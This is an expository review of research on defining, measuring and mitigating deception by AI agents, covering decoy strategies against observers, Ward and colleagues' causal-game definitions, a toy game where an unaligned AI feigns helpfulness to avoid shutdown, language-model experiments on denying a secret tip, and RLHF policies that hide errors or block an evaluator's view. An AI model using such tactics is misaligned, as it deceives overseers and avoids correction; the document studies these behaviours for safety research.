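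The observer uses inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates an agent's rewards from recordings of its behaviour. In a simulated network, it has to find one important agent among four decoys. Without deception, a neural-network version of the observer found the real agent in at least 99 of 100 runs. With suitable settings, diversionary and targeted deception reduced this to zero, and targeted deception made the observer pick the intended decoy every time. Under equivocal deception, it picked the real agent 36 times and the intended decoy 64 times. In every case, the agents kept at least 98% of the reward they could have earned without deception, partly because the decoys' rewards were only 1% of the real agent's, so they could act oddly and lose almost nothing.

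Diversionary and targeted deception left the observer worse off than a random guess among the five agents, which would be right 20% of the time. Equivocal deception left the observer better off than guessing, because the observer had correctly ruled out three decoys. Equivocal deception counts as deceptive only if the reference policy, the alternative used for comparison, is the agents' normal behaviour.

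Although the aims concern beliefs, the objectives don't contain them. For diversionary deception, the agents maximise

$$R(x) + \beta\,\lVert x - x^* \rVert^2$$

Here *x* lists how often the agents take each action in each state, with later steps counting less, and *R(x)* is their total reward. *x*\* is the same list for the best policy without deception. The second term is the squared distance between the two lists, so it rewards the agents for behaving differently from normal. At β = 0.4, the observer never picked the real agent, but at β = 0.9 it did so 42 times. A stronger incentive to act differently can therefore make the observer more accurate, and finding out whether it does requires measuring the observer's conclusions.

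### How deeply each side reasons

Agents can also reason about what others believe when their reward doesn't depend on it. In cognitive hierarchy models, each agent has a depth of mentalising. An agent at depth −1 reacts to events without modelling anyone. An agent at depth 0 assumes that its opponent is at depth −1 and infers what the opponent wants from its actions. An agent at depth 1 models those inferences, so it can choose actions for their effect on what a depth-0 agent will conclude.

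Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, applied this idea to a buyer and a seller. The buyer's choices reveal its preferences, which the seller can use. Each agent modelled the other and maximised only its own reward. Buyers learned to distort what their choices conveyed, reducing the mutual information between their preferences and their actions, as a negative β would. Sellers became sceptical and learned to reinterpret the buyers' signals or ignore them. The fall in mutual information shows that the buyers became harder to read, but we would have to examine a particular seller's beliefs to find out whether the buyers also misled it.

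Agents in such a hierarchy can't correctly model opponents that reason more deeply than they do. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gives the shallower agent a defence called the ℵ-IPOMDP. The agent compares its opponent's behaviour with what its model predicts. If the mismatch is too large, it stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy, such as walking away from a game it would normally continue. The defence led to more equal results in a repeated bargaining game and in a zero-sum game with a hidden payoff table.

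The alarm goes off when the agent's model doesn't fit the opponent, whether or not the opponent is deceiving it. A guard that had never encountered mud would be just as surprised by a runner that was only avoiding the mud. Too much suspicion can also hurt the agent. In the simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents came to believe that an honest partner was trying to trick them, and earned lower rewards as a result.

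The ℵ-IPOMDP paper measures deception by the victim's regret, which is how much less it earns than a deeper reasoner would in its place. Suppose the guard in the table above has to choose an exit after the runner's first step. Against the runner that tosses a coin, the trusting guard chooses correctly 50% of the time, and no guard could do better, so its regret is zero. Against the reversed runner, it is right 10% of the time, but a guard that understood the reversal would be right 90% of the time. In this example, regret separates concealment from misdirection, while mutual information did not.

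Regret doesn't explain the runner's behaviour, though. The guard would have the same regret if the runner had stepped the wrong way to avoid mud. Regret also misses false beliefs that don't reduce the victim's reward. Kim and colleagues discuss a related definition based on a listener's regret at having listened to a speaker. They prefer a definition based on beliefs, which also works for observers that have no rewards.

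### Letting the reward choose the direction

Aitchison and colleagues' bonus always pays for making others less sure of an agent's true role, even when it would help to be recognised. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, propose a method that lets the game's reward decide whether to hide or reveal a role. The agent keeps an estimate **b** of what each observer believes about its role and updates it after every action:

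$$\mathbf{b}_{t+1} = \operatorname{softmax}(\boldsymbol{\ell}_t + \log \mathbf{b}_t)$$

The vector **ℓ** contains the logarithm of the action's probability under each role. The belief update is Bayes's rule, written so that training can calculate how a small change in the policy would alter later beliefs. Another network learns to predict the reward expected from a set of beliefs. Training then pushes the policy towards actions that should, *k* steps later, produce beliefs with high predicted reward.

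Sane and colleagues tested the method in Rescue the General and Avalon. In Avalon, a game usually played through conversation, two spies try to sabotage three other players' missions without being identified. The table shows win rates with standard errors.

| Training | Rescue the General | Avalon |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.343 ± 0.032 |
| Bayesian belief manipulation | 0.047 ± 0.011 | 0.243 ± 0.098 |
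| Belief shaping, *k* = 1 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | 0.363 ± 0.110 |
| Belief shaping, *k* = 3 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | 0.423 ± 0.088 |
| Belief shaping, *k* = 5 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | 0.413 ± 0.039 |
| Belief shaping, *k* = 1, separate view for each observer | Not tested | 0.557 ± 0.048 |

The clearest gain came in Avalon, when the agent estimated separately what each observer thought it could see. In Rescue the General, the errors are so large that the apparent advantage at *k* = 3 may be due to chance. Sane and colleagues attribute the drop at *k* = 5 to errors in the estimated beliefs, which build up as the agent looks further ahead.

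Bayesian belief manipulation did worse than training on the game reward alone, whereas Aitchison and colleagues found that it helped. The two results may be compatible, because the original score gives red 5 points when time runs out, so a red soldier that hid well could improve its score without killing the general more often. Sane and colleagues offer another explanation, that an agent rewarded for hiding at every step becomes so cautious that observers easily detect it, but they don't test this.

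The caution may have a simpler reason. Except in the version with separate views, the shaping agent assumes that observers think it sees exactly what it does, and a single network supplies the policies for every role. The imagined observers therefore know both the agent's policy and its observations. If Sane and colleagues also calculated the belief-manipulation bonus this way, the bonus could never average above zero, and a red soldier could do no better than act like everyone else.

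Belief shaping without separate views has the same limit. It can mislead the imagined observers in single games but not on average. An agent may therefore win more often by concealing its role, by misleading others at the right moment, or by making itself clear to its allies. Win rates don't distinguish between these explanations. Sane and colleagues also tested the agents only with partners and opponents that had trained alongside them.

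### When the real observer is someone else

All these methods depend on assumptions about the observer, and a few experiments show what happens when those assumptions are wrong. Ornik and Topcu planned the robbers' moves on the assumption that police reconsider with probability 0.1 after each move, then changed the true probability. Small errors made little difference, but errors larger than 0.1 could lower the robbers' earnings considerably.

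Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested their planned paths on 320 people. Each participant saw part of one path through a grid with obstacles and guessed where it was going. Paths that exaggerated movement towards a decoy led to ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest path did. But the simple rule of walking to the decoy first and then to the real goal also worked well, so people's mistakes on this map don't show that the model describes how they reason.

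In a second study, with 240 people and four possible goals, the planned paths fooled more people than paths that followed the simple rule. They did no better than a rival planner's paths at producing wrong first guesses, but they did better when the researchers also counted second guesses. Each participant judged only one path, so nobody could learn the trick over repeated trials.

The model also includes observers that no path can mislead. If the observer expects the agent to move at random, every goal stays equally likely whatever the agent does, and the planner takes the shortest path. At the other extreme, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* uses a trusting listener, so a false statement counts as misleading even if a real listener would have discounted it.

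A designer who rewards agents for causing false beliefs is deliberately training them to attempt misdirection, but whether they succeed depends on observers that the reward formula only approximates. In Rescue the General, one could test this by replaying a game from a blue soldier's point of view, replacing a red soldier's walk to the trees with an action that earns no bonus, and checking whether the blue soldier becomes more likely to shoot the red soldier. If the output of blue's prediction network changes but blue's actions stay the same, red has learned to cause errors in a network that the researchers discard after training.

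## A war game and the definition of deception by intention

When a designer rewards an agent for causing false beliefs, we know what the training was meant to favour. For an agent trained only to win, we can instead ask whether it would still behave the same way if the effect on the listener were certain to happen anyway. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) used this idea to define deception in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*. They started from a philosophical definition, in which deceiving someone means intentionally giving them a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. They then replaced "belief" and "intention" with tests of behaviour, which avoids arguing about whether an AI system has a mind.

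### Payoffs and best policies

Their main example is a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The defender knows its own strength and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An attacker sees that choice, but not the defender's strength, and decides whether to attack.

The defender gets 2 if the attacker holds back. It also gets 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or sparing a strong one, and nothing otherwise. These are the defender's payoffs:

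| | Defends, no attack | Defends, attack | Retreats, no attack | Retreats, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the defender is honest, so it defends when strong and retreats when weak. The attacker's best policy is to attack whenever the defender retreats, which earns it 1 every time. The defender averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

Against this attacker, a weak defender gets 2 by defending instead of 1. If the defender always defends, its average rises to 2.9. The attacker still has no reason to attack a defender that defends, since it gets 0.9 on average by holding back and 0.1 by attacking. Neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Compared with honesty, the defender gets 0.1 more and the attacker 0.1 less.

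### The game as a causal graph

Ward and colleagues' tests compare what a player did with what it would have done in a slightly different game. They make these comparisons exact by using structural causal games, which Hammond, Fox and colleagues developed in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) by combining causal models with game theory.

A structural causal game has three kinds of variable. Chance variables describe the environment, decision variables record what the players do, and utility variables hold their payoffs. The war game has one chance variable (the defender's type), two decisions and two utilities. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. If the second is a decision, the arrow means that the player sees the first variable before choosing. The defender's type has an arrow to the defender's decision but not to the attacker's,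 and this missing arrow represents the game's partial observability.

Every chance or utility variable has a rule that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it. The players supply the rules for the decisions, called policies. All the randomness comes from background variables, and a setting gives each of these a value. Given a setting, the policies determine everything else. The war game has two settings, one for each type of defender.

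An intervention replaces a variable's rule from outside the game, for instance by fixing its value regardless of the variables with arrows into it. Its effect can depend on whether the players choose their policies before or after learning of it. Suppose an outsider forces the defender to retreat whatever its type. If both players have already settled on their policies, the attacker sees a retreat and attacks. If the attacker knows about the intervention before choosing a policy, it learns nothing about the defender's type from a retreat, and it holds back because the defender is probably strong. Hammond and colleagues' framework covers both kinds of intervention.

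The tests for belief and intention depend on how a player would have chosen, so they need the kind of intervention that is made before the players choose their policies. Its effect is easy to calculate in a small game, but a trained network can't choose its policy again, so an experimenter has to retrain it or rely on its ability to adapt during play.

### Belief as behaviour

Ward and colleagues define an agent as believing a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false.

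To apply the test to the proposition "the defender is strong", we add the missing arrow so that the attacker can observe whether the proposition is true. The attacker would then attack only weak defenders. In the actual equilibrium it never attacks, so it always acts as though the defender were strong. It therefore meets both conditions for believing the proposition, and that belief is false when the defender is weak.

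Philosophers call this acceptance and distinguish it from belief. The attacker holds back whenever it gives "strong" a probability above 0.5, so a probability of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise.

The test can also miss a false lead. In Signaling System 1.2, the male's belief moved away from the truth when an amphibious female sent M1, but he went to the beach. He would have gone to dry land if he had known that she was terrestrial, so by this test he did not believe she was terrestrial.

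### What the defender intends

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the fullest version of the test for intention. It compares the agent's policy, π, with a reference policy, π̂, that the agent could have followed instead. An agent intends certain outcomes if guaranteeing them would have made the reference policy at least as good:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

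The left side is the agent's expected utility under its own policy. The right side is its expected utility under the reference policy, except that in the settings *W* the variables *Y* take the values they would have had under π. No smaller set of variables or settings may satisfy the inequality.

For the war game, let π be the policy of always defending and π̂ the honest policy. Honesty earns 2.8 and always defending earns 2.9, so the inequality fails. If the attacker were certain to spare a weak defender, honesty would earn 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3, and the inequality would hold. The defender therefore intends the attacker to hold back when the defender is weak, but not when it is strong, because an honest defender would also have defended then, with the same result.

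The rule about smaller sets prevents side effects from counting as intended. In Ward and colleagues' example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still burn it down if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore didn't intend to destroy the car, although he knew that it would happen.

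The 2023 paper used an older test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent intends the best possible outcome of any variable it means to influence. The 2024 paper gives a counterexample in which a recommender system earns reward while its users watch, and earns the most from users who fall asleep with the app running. The older test implies that the system intends only the sleeping users' viewing, which it can't affect, and not the viewing it causes by showing addictive videos. The two tests give the same result for the war game.

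### Three clauses and a weak defender

Ward and colleagues combine these parts. A sender deceives a listener about a proposition if

1. the sender intends to bring about the listener's decision,
2. the listener believes the proposition, and it is false, and
3. the sender does not believe the proposition.

A weak defender that defends meets the first clause because it does so to prevent an attack. It meets the second because the attacker acts as though the defender were strong. It meets the third because it would defend whatever its type, so its behaviour doesn't depend on whether the proposition is true.

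The third clause requires less than it appears to. By the same test, this defender doesn't believe that it is weak either, although it observes its own type. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) sets a stricter requirement. It holds that a deceiver must privately keep an accurate picture of the facts while misleading someone else, and it advises caution where experiments can't establish both.

Two more examples show what the clauses exclude. In the first, a tennis umpire who sees the ball with 99% accuracy calls it in when it was out. The player believes the call, but so does the umpire, so the third clause is not met. In the second, a submarine truthfully reports the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the other submarine forms a false belief. The sender did not intend this, so the first clause is not met.

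The war game has a second equilibrium that illustrates the same point without mistakes or noise. Both types retreat, and the attacker attacks only a defender that defends. The attacker again acts as though every defender were strong and is again wrong one time in ten. But a weak defender would also have retreated under the honest policy, so it did not retreat to prevent an attack and, by this definition, does not deceive the attacker.

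Yet in the first equilibrium, the weak defender doesn't move the attacker's belief away from the truth. The defender defends whether it is strong or weak, so the attacker learns nothing from the defence and its probability for "strong" stays at 0.9. The weak defender has only kept the attacker from learning that it is weak, which honest play would have revealed, so this is concealment. Ward and colleagues call it deception because the second clause of their definition requires a false belief but doesn't require the sender to have made that belief worse.

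### A defender that would defend anyway

Suppose a weak defender that retreats has to abandon supplies worth 1, so it no longer gains anything by retreating. Its payoffs are now the same as a strong defender's, and it would rather defend even if no attack could follow. Always defending earns 3 on average, while retreating when weak would earn 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, even if the attacker were certain to hold back. Guaranteeing that there will be no attack doesn't make retreating as good as defending, so the weak defender did not defend to prevent an attack, and its defence isn't deception. The attacker still has the same false belief as in the original game, and the two games would look the same on video.

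However, the 2024 definition allows an agent to have several reasons at once. In one of its examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax, and no single benefit would be enough to persuade her. If the graph of the war game has a separate variable for the supplies, the defender also has two reasons. A retreating defender guaranteed only the supplies could still be attacked, and one guaranteed only that the attacker holds back would still lose the supplies. Retreating becomes exactly as good as defending only when both are guaranteed, so the defender intends both outcomes and its defence is deception after all. The defence is not deception if the modeller leaves out the variable and builds the value of the supplies into the payoff.

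The same is true of the runner that avoids mud on the grid, whenever it would have lost if the guard had gone the right way. Counting both reasons is defensible, since both add to the reward that training reinforces. But then we can't use the definition to determine whether the agent would have behaved differently if the listener had ignored it. We can find that out by retraining the agent against a listener that never responds.

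### The version without intention

An earlier paper by the same three researchers left intention out. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, defined an incentive to deceive in terms of what would happen if the listener could see the truth. Roughly, at an equilibrium, the sender has this incentive if three things hold:

- The listener would have decided differently if the sender had followed some worse policy and the listener had responded as well as it could.
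- This influence disappears if the listener can observe the hidden fact.
- The listener's actual decision differs from the one it would make after observing that fact.

In their main example, a human decides whether to shut down an AI that is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned. The AI's utility is *VD<sub>S</sub>* + 10*D<sub>T</sub>*, where *V* is 1 if the AI is aligned and −1 if not, *D<sub>S</sub>* is 1 if it helps humans and −1 if not, and *D<sub>T</sub>* is −1 if the human shuts it down and 1 otherwise. In one equilibrium, both types of AI help, and the human never shuts the AI down. An unaligned AI gives up 2 units of utility by helping, but avoids the 20 it would lose by being shut down.

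The 2022 definition also covers side effects. In another example, an AI earns reward only for predicting very precisely whether a diamond is in a vault, and its human operator can't understand the predictions. The operator learns nothing, so the AI has an incentive to deceive by that definition, even though the operator's decision doesn't affect its reward. The intention test excludes this case because Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph has a path from its decision through that outcome to its utility, and this graph has no such path. The defender with supplies to protect also has an incentive to deceive by the 2022 definition, whichever way one draws its graph.

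The 2022 paper's remaining example is a system that can withhold an intelligence report it hasn't read. The system wants to prevent a nuclear launch, but the human wants to launch if an attack is coming. Without the report, the human launches only if an attack is more likely than not, so the system does best to withhold the report when an attack is unlikely. The three clauses count this as deception when an attack is coming, because the human wrongly acts as though none were and the system intended that result. The system would also withhold the report if it knew about the attack, so by the behavioural test it doesn't believe that there is no attack. Ward and colleagues expected a definition based on honesty to exclude this case, because the system doesn't know what it is hiding. Under the three clauses, such ignorance rules out deception only if the sender is mistaken in the way the umpire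 was.

Ward and colleagues saw the breadth of the 2022 definition as both a strength and a weakness. Showing that an agent is not deceptive under it gives a strong guarantee, but showing that an agent is deceptive reveals little about why it behaved as it did.

### Checking for deception during training

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) turns the three clauses into an algorithm that takes a causal game, the players' policies, a reference policy and a proposition. For every setting, the algorithm checks whether the sender intends the listener's decision, whether each player believes the proposition, and whether the proposition is true. If all three clauses hold in at least one setting, it labels the policy deceptive.

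They used this check as a shield. Training starts from a reference policy known to be safe. When the learner finds a better policy, the shield checks it for deception. If the policy isn't deceptive, it becomes the new reference policy. They compared this with path-specific objectives, a method that cuts the arrow from the sender's decision to the listener's decision during training, so the sender can't learn to influence the listener at all.

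One test was the war game, and the other was a betting game in which a number *X* is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The sender sees *X* and sends a number to the listener, who then bets on *X*. The sender normally gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the listener bets on the next number up, counting 0 as the number after 2. In those cases, a deceptive sender reports the next number instead of *X*. The listener's best strategy is still to follow the reports, because nine in ten are true.

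| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | Deceptive, highest reward | Deceptive, highest reward |
| Path-specific objectives | Not deceptive, best honest reward | Not deceptive, below best honest reward |
| Shielding | Not deceptive, best honest reward | Not deceptive, best honest reward |

Cutting the arrow works in the war game because the defender still has a reason to prefer the honest action. In the betting game, the sender can earn reward only by influencing the listener, so without the arrow the sender learns nothing and the listener has to guess.

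The same algorithm flags both games, but the two deceptive policies affect belief differently. In the betting game, a false report lowers the listener's probability for the true number from 1/3 to 1/10, even if the listener knows exactly how often the sender lies. This is misdirection, whereas the weak defender's policy leaves the attacker's belief unchanged.

Both games are simple enough to solve by hand. They last one step, the listener's policy is fixed, and the algorithm checks every setting. Checking every setting would be impractical in a game like Stratego. Sahbane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. Its definition of deception comes from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), a longer paper by Ward, Everitt and colleagues.

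### Compared with what, and about what?

The result of the check depends on the reference policy. The table shows the results of the intention test for a defender that always defends, which earns 2.9 in the original war game.

| Reference policy | Its payoff | Its payoff if the attacker never attacks | Does the defender intend to prevent an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.8 | 3.0 | Yes, when weak |
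| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 | No |
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 | No |

If the reference policy is to always retreat, the defender doesn't seem to intend to prevent an attack, because a strong defender would rather defend in any case. In the last row, the reference policy does as well as the defender's own policy even without any guarantee. A shield that starts from a deceptive policy would therefore let the same deception through. Ward and colleagues partly address this by using a set of reference policies, where one suitable policy is enough to establish intention, but someone still has to choose the set.

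The test is also problematic for agents that are indifferent between their options. Suppose the defender is strong with probability 0.4 instead of 0.9. In one equilibrium, weak defenders defend two times in three, and the attacker attacks half of those that defend. After a defence, the attacker's probability for "strong" is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5. A weak defender that defends has moved this probability from 0.4 to 0.5, away from the truth. But it earns 1 on average whether it defends or retreats, so the honest policy is already just as good, and by the test the defender doesn't intend to prevent an attack.

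This game has misdirection but no deception, whereas the original had deception even though no belief changed. Bluffs in three-card poker have the same problem, because betting the Jack at equilibrium earns the same as checking it. If the opponent folds slightly more often than it should, bluffing earns more than checking and can count as intentional. It seems odd that such a small change in the opponent can turn the same bet from honest to deceptive.

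The choice of proposition also matters. Suppose the shield in the betting game checks only "*X* is 0", and a sender lies when *X* is 0 or 1, by reporting 1 or 2, but always tells the truth when *X* is 2. The sender would pass the check because it never makes the listener wrongly believe that *X* is 0.

Finally, the definition is meant to separate false beliefs from ignorance, but a listener that has to act may appear to believe something when it is only guessing. On the grid, a guard that considers both exits equally likely and stays in the middle has no belief about which one is open. If it instead picks the west exit at random, it acts just as it would if it had seen that the west exit was open. The definition would then count a runner that only concealed its goal as deceiving the guard in about half of all episodes.

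### Testing trained agents and language models

In the war game, an agent's utility and options are known, so one can calculate what it would have done. For other systems, Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural test, in which one fixes an outcome and observes whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this test is equivalent to the original definition if the agent always adapts optimally when an outcome is fixed and switches policy only to gain utility.

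CoinRun is a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of each level. One trained agent ran past a coin placed directly in front of it and continued to the end, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running right. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

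They also tested GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, it told the user to call emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin instead, so by the test it had intended the user to get medical help. Given the goal of making a user say "banana", it kept hinting until the user said the word, and it continued if the user said "apple" instead.

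The test worked less well in a third case, in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made harmlessness weigh more heavily than helpfulness. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a similar obstacle, which is that a language model's apparent beliefs change easily with context and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

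The test can also miss intentions in agents that have stopped adapting. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used multiple-choice questions to test whether models took unethical steps to reach a goal. In one, the user wanted a better job, but the only suitable one was their superior's, and the options included spreading rumours about the superior. A second version removed the obstacle. A model counted as intending the unethical step only if it chose that step in the first version and dropped it in the second. Llama-13b-chat had the lowest score for unethical intent, but it typically chose the unethical option in both versions. A frozen policy that keeps feinting at opponents that don't respond could get a low score for the same reason.

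### Whose intention?

Researchers still disagree on how to define deception and whether it must be intentional. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites an earlier review that found no formal definition of deception in 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games. The survey *AI Deception* sets intention aside.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, accepts that deceit requires intent but argues that researchers infer it too easily. One of his experiments comes close to the test for intention. Two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, each played a trading system that had acted on a secret tip about a merger. A manager then asked whether the system had received non-public information. In some versions, the manager already knew about the tip, so a denial couldn't mislead her. Gemma's preference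 for denying the tip was 33 percentage points higher when she didn't know about it than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

This is evidence that the effect on the listener influenced the models' answers, but how much depended on the wording. The differences were 59 and 25 points for positively framed questions, and 8 points and 1 point for negatively framed ones.

Shkolnikov also examined the purpose of the models' answers. Telling the trading system to maximise returns raised Gemma's preference for hiding the tip by 12 points when hiding it protected the gains and by 3 points when hiding it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The instruction should have made both models less willing to hide the tip when doing so lost money. He treats this comparison as exploratory, because the models did not reliably register which payoff applied. Still, a change in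 behaviour after the researcher states a goal doesn't prove that the agent is pursuing that goal.

Single answers can mislead researchers too. Shkolnikov asked the models factual questions about a record they had just seen, and measured which answer they preferred before random sampling picked one. Sampling sometimes produced a false answer when the model preferred the true one. Researchers who compare one response before an intervention with one after it could mistake this randomness for a change of policy. Ward, Yang and colleagues reduced the risk by turning off random sampling in their tests of intention.

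Shkolnikov's broadest objection is that none of these experiments shows that a deceptive objective belongs to the model, since it could have come from the prompt or the training data. That matters for claims about a model's agency, but it doesn't count against Ward and colleagues' definition, which doesn't depend on where an objective came from. GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" only because it was prompted to. Every agent trained by reinforcement learning gets its objective from a reward that someone else wrote, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows for objectives that come from outside the agent.

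## Policies judged by people who see only part of what happened

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgments to train a simulated robot to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched pairs of video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. A program estimated a reward function from these choices, and the robot trained on the estimate. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be grasping it.

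The researchers observed where the hand went, and the rest is inference. OpenAI wrote that such policies "trick the evaluators". Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, cite the case as a sign that training on human judgement can lead a model to deceptively shape what a person sees. Neither account records what the evaluators believed, although anyone who preferred those clips presumably thought the hand was holding the ball. There is also no evidence that the robot represented the camera or the people watching. It started by moving at random, so its hand may first have blocked the view by chance, and good ratings would have been enough to reinforce that position.

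OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. This changed what the evaluators saw but not the task, so if the lines worked, the false grasp had depended on the evaluators' limited view.

An evaluator differs from most audiences because its rating is the policy's reward. A policy trained on ratings gains as soon as someone rates it too highly, whereas a bluff in poker works only if the opponent folds.

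### Judged return and true return

Training on human judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and developers use it widely for chatbots. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what it teaches a policy when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. They call the full sequence of states a trajectory, *s*. Its true return, *G(s)*, is the total reward the evaluator would give it with full knowledge. The evaluator sees only the observations *O(s)*, forms a belief *B* about which trajectory produced them, and judges by the average return under that belief:

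$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

The more two clips differ in judged return, *G*<sub>obs</sub>, the more likely the evaluator is to prefer the one with the higher judged return. Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF recovers *G*<sub>obs</sub> up to a constant if comparisons are unlimited and each state always produces the same observation. RLHF therefore favours the policy with the highest average judged return, *J*<sub>obs</sub>, which may not have the highest average true return, *J*.

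The evaluator can be wrong in two directions:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

The first is the overestimation error and the second the underestimation error. Averaging them over the trajectories a policy produces gives $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures relative to a reference policy, for which they take the policy with the highest true return:

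- **Deceptive inflation** means that the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and a higher judged return.
- **Overjustification** means that it has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but a lower true return.

Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor explaining last week's work. The advisor ends up better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

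### Why one of the two must appear

The main theorem is about a policy π that has the highest judged return but not the highest true return. Compared with a policy π\* that has the highest true return but not the highest judged return, π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof starts from the fact that $E^+ - E^-$ always equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, since at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging this for each policy and subtracting one result from the other gives

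$$[\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^+(\pi^*)] + [\bar E^-(\pi^*) - \bar E^-(\pi)] = [J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)] + [J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)]$$

Both brackets on the right are positive, because π looks better than π\* but is actually worse. At least one bracket on the left must therefore be positive too. If the first is positive, π shows deceptive inflation, and if the second is positive, π shows overjustification.

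*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a lower bound on the evaluator's error. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's errors favour it over the best policy by at least the difference in their true returns.

The theorem doesn't guarantee deception, because a policy can satisfy it through overjustification alone, which may leave the evaluator with no false beliefs.

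### A hidden error message

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent sets up software on a computer, and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, for a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, which needs those drivers. The reward is 10 if the CUDA installation succeeds and −5 if it fails. The agent can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages, but the reward for a failure hidden this way is −6, because the evaluator dislikes concealed failures.

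A hidden failure to install CUDA and a decision to stop before trying leave the same log, which shows only that the drivers were installed. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees this log thinks the two explanations are equally likely. The true return is −5 after a hidden failure and 1 after stopping, so the evaluator estimates the average, −2, in both cases.

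| Policy after installing the drivers | True return | Judged return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

RLHF selects the second policy, which shows deceptive inflation compared with the first. This can happen even with a suspicious evaluator, because hiding errors looks better than logging them as long as the evaluator puts the chance that a silent log hides a failure below 5/6. If the evaluator puts it at 0.8, the agent loses 4.8 for a silent log relative to stopping openly, and 5 for a visible failure.

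More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the agent should stop, but the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator estimates its value at −4.4. Trying CUDA with errors logged is worth −2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly, so RLHF selects this option. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, only to show that it hasn't hidden a failure. This is overjustification, and it occurs even though the evaluator believes nothing false.

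### Does a silent log mislead?

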